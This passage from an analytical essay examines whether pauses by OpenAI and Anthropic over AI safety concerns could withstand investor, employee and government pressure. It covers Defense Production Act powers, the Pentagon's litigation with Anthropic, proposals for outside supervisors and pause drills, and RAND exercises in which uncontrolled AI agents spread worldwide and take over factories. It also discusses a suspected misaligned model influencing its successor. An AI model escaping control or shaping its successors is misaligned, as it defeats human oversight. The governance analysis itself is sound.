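This incentive is weakest for the worst disasters. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so beyond that point greater harm to the public costs its shareholders nothing more. An accident at one company can also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that an incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A company that bears the expense of pausing can therefore still be hurt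 by a rival's mistake.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with Californian and European rules. This document is narrower than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and lacks the instruction to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI risks fines under California's law if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, but the instruction to halt doesn't have the same legal backing.

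Employees may have more influence. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI before the August pause, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the labs were "gambling with our lives". But employees who own shares gain from a high valuation, so they may support a short pause but object to a long one.

Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. This competition is useful, but it rewards pauses that the public can see. Stopping the use of a model for internal research might do more good and attract no attention.

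### How firmly the pauses held

On a favourable reading, the 2026 pauses worked as intended. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped risky work, found weaknesses, repaired many of them and resumed with stricter controls. OpenAI kept its largest RL run on hold after other training resumed, and never restarted the run that reached the internet in September. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. On this view, it would be silly to criticise a pause for ending once the repairs were finished.

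On the other reading, the pauses disrupted the companies too little to show much about whether a pause would survive commercial pressure. Most lasted weeks, customers kept their access to existing models, and OpenAI's total RL computing barely fell in the week after it restricted Astra. Each company also decided for itself when it had done enough. Outside evaluators later examined some of OpenAI's safeguards, but METR's researchers did not start work inside Anthropic until October, after its summer pauses. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

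A pause is good evidence of a company's commitment only if a careless company would have been unlikely to pause too. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a company is careful or careless. After a public break-in, perhaps 95 percent of careful companies and 70 percent of careless ones would pause for two weeks, since customers and regulators would be watching. Seeing the pause would then raise the outsider's estimate that the company is careful from 50 percent to only 58 percent. If 60 percent of careful companies and 15 percent of careless ones would shelve a finished product, seeing a company do so would raise the estimate to 80 percent. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why even a creditable pause may change few people's minds.

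By that standard, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the most persuasive decision of the year. However, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI did not have to give up its most capable line of work.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues for a stricter standard, under which a governed pause must restrain the building of the next model, begin before release, and follow a rule the company accepted in advance. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra came closest but fell short on the third requirement. The essay also argues that nobody around Anthropic can now enforce such a pause, whether management, customers, its chip suppliers, future shareholders or the Trust.

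The favourable reading seems right about the repairs, but the sceptical reading seems right about what the pauses imply for the future. Both companies stopped while they had plenty of money and, in most cases, a fairly clear list of things to fix. Neither had to withdraw its most profitable model for months on evidence as ambiguous as the case against Agent-4.

### Testing the power to refuse

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes four questions for testing whether anyone in a company could stop AI development. The first two are who inside the company can stop training, deployment or a running agent, rather than only recommend or request a stop, and whether that decision would hold if competitors continued. The other two are what an outside checker who disagrees can do, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it.

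A satisfactory answer to each has to include:

- a named person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested while independent observers watched, or an admission that this hasn't happened.

OpenAI's safety committee does fairly well on releases because it has a named chair, a dated agreement and two formal requests for delay, although no outsider observed the requests. OpenAI can also cite dates when it stopped training, but it has not named who was responsible for those decisions. Anthropic's policy identifies the two offices that decide and requires the company to explain its decisions in risk reports, but it doesn't require a count of decisions that changed after someone objected.

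Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of stops alone would be misleading, because frequent stops might mean alert supervisors or poor earlier checks. They also want protection for junior staff who object, modelled on the Toyota production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory without punishment. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives staff something similar for a single training run, provided managers don't penalise those who use it.

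For outside control, the paper proposes a supervisor inside each company whom the company does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. All the participating companies would pay the supervisors' salaries through a common fund. A supervisor could block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The companies could begin with a contract, but the paper argues that lasting authority would require a law.

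The comparison with banking shows a weakness in the proposal. Switzerland's financial regulator had extensive powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor could be just as reluctant to stop a company worth over a trillion dollars. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the theories behind their proposals don't prove the measures would work.

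A company could start with a drill to test whether it can pause. Outside evaluators would pick a day without warning, a member of the safety staff would order a real training run to stop, and the evaluators would record how long it took, who tried to overrule the order and who approved the restart. This would interrupt training for perhaps a day. The drill would be a much better test in the week before a share offering or a major release, and a company's refusal to schedule one then would be some evidence that a pause there would not survive commercial pressure.

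## Whether a government would force the company to resume

Directors, investors and employees may all accept a pause that their government wants to end. To force a company to resume, a government must want the work to continue, have the legal power or enough leverage to insist, and get people to do the work. It could easily meet one of these conditions but not another.

In February 2026, the American government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models without certain limits. But in June it cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models, and later that year it did not interfere with the companies' own pauses.

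### What Washington wanted

The June interventions pushed towards stopping. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with classifiers that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected security teams and companies that run infrastructure.

Three days later, the Commerce Department used an unpublished export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez (2026) recounts the episode in *The Law of Stop*.

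The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do much the same. Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass, then redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, under protest. The request was based on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the directive stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement for developing new models.

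The government can therefore act very quickly when it sees a danger, even without a specific law. But in both cases it was concerned with who could use a model. By Perez's account, the directive did not require Anthropic to stop training. A government with the same concern could keep a model off the market while urging the company to continue developing it privately. If the model is misaligned, that is close to the worst combination, because a model can most easily influence its successor when it is deployed internally.

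President Trump's later statements make this combination plausible. At the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, then signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it doesn't require a company to pause or enable the government to end a pause. On October 4, Gizmodo reported, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The new title gives Clayton no new legal powers, but it does give the White House an official to contact companies on its behalf.

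No government appears to have objected publicly to any of the 2026 pauses, or to have asked OpenAI or Anthropic to resume. Trump and China's *Global Times* criticised Amodei's separate proposal to slow the whole industry. The lack of objection to the pauses is only mildly reassuring, because the US government had little reason to complain. The pauses were short, existing customers kept their models, and other American companies carried on.

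### Four exercises at RAND

In 2025, officials and analysts rehearsed a much worse emergency in four games run by the research institute RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that each game had 11 to 14 players, 50 in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one game every player had worked in government, but analysts were a large majority in the other three.

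The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. They first learned that a cyberattack by an unknown attacker on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

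Before the players knew who had attacked, they disagreed about what to do, because the best responses to different suspects were incompatible. They thought the United States should prepare for a wider conflict if China had attacked, but work with China to lock down networks if an AI had. Some steps made sense either way, such as isolating datacenters that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

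Players in every game also wanted to shut down selected machines, but they thought the government had little ability to do so and would need the companies' help. They asked for a back channel to China, better tools for analysing AI models, and ways to counterattack.

In all four games, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during the crisis. A government under attack might want a paused company to resume development for the same reason, and the company's strongest model would be the obvious one to ask for.

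The games can't show whether officials would make that demand, because nobody asked them. The agents were already loose when each game began, whereas a company's safety team may have only a few odd test results. Nobody played the company, so nobody could refuse on its behalf. The games lasted two hours, with options prepared in advance, and the players faced no political consequences for shutting things down. Smith and colleagues ran the games to collect ideas about what the government lacks, and they don't claim to predict what it would do.

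### What the Defense Production Act allows

If the American government wanted the work to continue, its most obvious legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's main section contains two quite different powers.

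One power lets the government require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody seriously disputes it. It would get the government faster access to a model that the company already sells, but it wouldn't restart development.

The other power is much broader. The President can require a company to accept and perform contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration metals such as aluminium and copper, but it has rarely allocated anything since, so courts have said little about how far the power extends.

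Lawyers disagree about whether the government can make a company supply something it doesn't already make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, notes that some federal agencies have assumed it can. He thinks the law would have to grant this power clearly, and it doesn't. A regulation also lets companies reject priority orders for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also recently been sceptical when the executive claims vast powers based on unclear wording.

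Rozenshtein applies this to two demands the government might make of Anthropic. One is for the existing model without the limits in Anthropic's contract. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without those limits. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

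The government would have a harder case if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But Anthropic could also argue that training choices are a form of speech that the First Amendment stops the government from compelling, a question courts haven't settled.

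In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute, so the case is only a partial guide.

An order to end a pause could take several forms, and the same reasoning gives different answers for each.

| What the government might order | How strong its case looks |
|---|---|
| Faster service from a model already on sale | Strong, but it leaves the pause in place |
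| Use of a finished model the company has never sold | Unclear; the model exists, but the company doesn't supply it |
| Resuming RL training of a suspect model | Weak to moderate; this resembles developing a new product |
| Transferring the company's chips to a rival | Perhaps stronger than forcing it to train, because the Act covers facilities, but untested for this purpose |

Only the first of these has much precedent. In AI 2027, the President uses the Act for something like the last one, taking computing power from OpenBrain's rivals during the slowdown. A president could use the same authority to take chips from a company that had paused.

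Refusing a formal order carries criminal penalties, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it temporarily. Rozenshtein adds that the government may not need to win in court if the threat alone changes the company's behaviour.

When he wrote, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026. The administration was still using it in October to fund fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026), but that funding did not involve the Act's power to compel companies.

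### The threat to Anthropic

The closest real test of whether a government would compel an AI company was a dispute over limits on use, not a pause. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see how the department used the model.

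*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives an undisputed account of the February 24 meeting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the limits.

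The two threats are hard to reconcile. One treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers, called the threat an attempt to make a company redesign "the safety architecture of its product". According to the court, Hegseth only wanted the contractual limits removed, the demand Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable chance of defending.

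Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act by then, so it is not known whether the threat would have worked.

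On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use it in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

### What the courts said

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. It won in California and lost in Washington.

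The California court found on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, most of which relied on a claim the government had since backed away from, that Anthropic could access its model after delivery. Officials had also kept negotiating with the company right after blacklisting it, and one wrote that "we are very close here". The court did not think people would treat a suspected saboteur that way. But it accepted that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

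On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the separate designation by two votes to one. The statute in the California case requires an adversary who might commit sabotage, while the statute in the D.C. Circuit case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even though it meant no harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send the government updates, although the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter the delivered model.

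This reasoning could apply to a company that pauses. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reads the statute as applying when a supplier's actions could deny or limit functions that the government believes it needs. A company that withdrew a misaligned model from military customers would be doing this, even if its reasons were good. The statute would be harder to apply to a halt in training or internal research, because the product the government already has would still work.

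The case isn't over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

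The speed of a court ruling may matter more to a paused company than the outcome. Anthropic won a first, temporary ruling in California on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That was 23 days after the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and the final judgment took almost six months. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. A court can act faster in an emergency, but a company that expects a long fight may resume before any judge rules.

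### Levers that need no order

A procurement ban makes refusal expensive but doesn't compel a company to comply. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, which is tiny compared with its revenue. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, and it still refused. Its refusal is weak evidence of what other companies would do, especially since rivals had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too.

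Government contracts could create pressure earlier. A contract could require the company to deliver new models by fixed dates, with penalties for delay, so that a pause would put the company in breach. Before signing, while it still has some bargaining power, a careful company would insist on an exception that lets it pause if it finds signs of misalignment.

The June directive could keep foreign staff from accessing a model, but no export rule can order a company to train one. Officials could still encourage a company to resume development by offering to lift export restrictions on its products.

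The government could also ignore the paused company and help its rivals with contracts, chips or faster permits for datacenters. This may be the most likely response, because it needs no confrontation and leading models usually hold first place for only weeks. It would also undercut the pause by raising q, the chance in the earlier comparison that a rival takes the lead, and that rival may have trained its model in much the same way. A company planning to pause should therefore show officials its evidence early, before they decide that the problem is one reluctant supplier.

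Replacing the managers would be the most drastic step. None of the powers that Rozenshtein describes lets the President appoint a company's executives. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. Congress could authorize a seizure, but probably not within the few weeks that a typical pause lasts. Privately urging directors and investors to replace the managers would be quicker and much harder for outsiders to detect.

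### If the staff refuse

A valid order would be addressed to the company, so its researchers could still resign. How much this matters depends on what the government wants done. Putting a finished model back into internal use may only require a few engineers to restore its access. Resuming a large training run takes many specialists who know the company's software, and they can work slowly or find reasons for another test without openly disobeying.

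OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power a nearly united workforce has. But staff would probably be divided over a pause for misalignment, and those most worried about the model would be the first to leave. The government might then get its training run without the people most likely to notice problems. I think this would be a success only for an official who cared solely about speed.

The government could also move the model to a rival whose staff were willing to work on it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, so some employees do sympathize with a rival company. But signing a brief is much easier than refusing an assignment, and the brief was about a ban on a competitor, not a model they considered dangerous.

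Automated AI research weakens the staff's position further. OpenAI's research agents still need people to plan the work and often to step in. But if AI systems come to do nearly all the research, a government could replace researchers who object with more copies of a model, perhaps the one suspected of misalignment. In AI 2027, OpenBrain could probably have managed without most of its human programmers but could hardly have continued without Agent-4. A refusal by staff is therefore a much better safeguard in 2026 than it would be at a company in OpenBrain's position.

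### China, the European Union and Britain

The Chinese government could probably force a company to resume more easily than the American government could. Public AI services in China need government approval, the Communist Party has branches inside large companies, and executives are unlikely to defeat the leadership in court. The same powers would let the government impose a pause quickly. Whether it would want a company to resume is as uncertain as it is for the American government, and no Chinese developer has tested this by publicly pausing a frontier model over misalignment.

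Almost all of the European Union's powers over AI are powers to stop or restrict it. Its AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The Act gives the Commission no comparable power to order a developer to train one. Britain relies mainly on voluntary agreements, under which its AI Security Institute tests companies' models. British ministers have some influence over Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London, but its parent company is American and would also have to answer to the American government.

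Laws in most places have few rules on stopping AI systems and even fewer on restarting them. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop an AI system, and none fully specified what a company must preserve after a stop or when it may resume. He proposes emergency powers to order a halt, a duty to keep systems stoppable, and a guarantee that independent evaluators can access the evidence.

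Those powers would help with a company that refuses to stop, but a company that wants to continue a pause needs a different protection, such as a rule that no agency may order work on a suspect model to resume until independent evaluators have examined the evidence. Without such a rule, a company can refuse and go to court, as Anthropic did, but it has no specific legal right to finish its investigation first.
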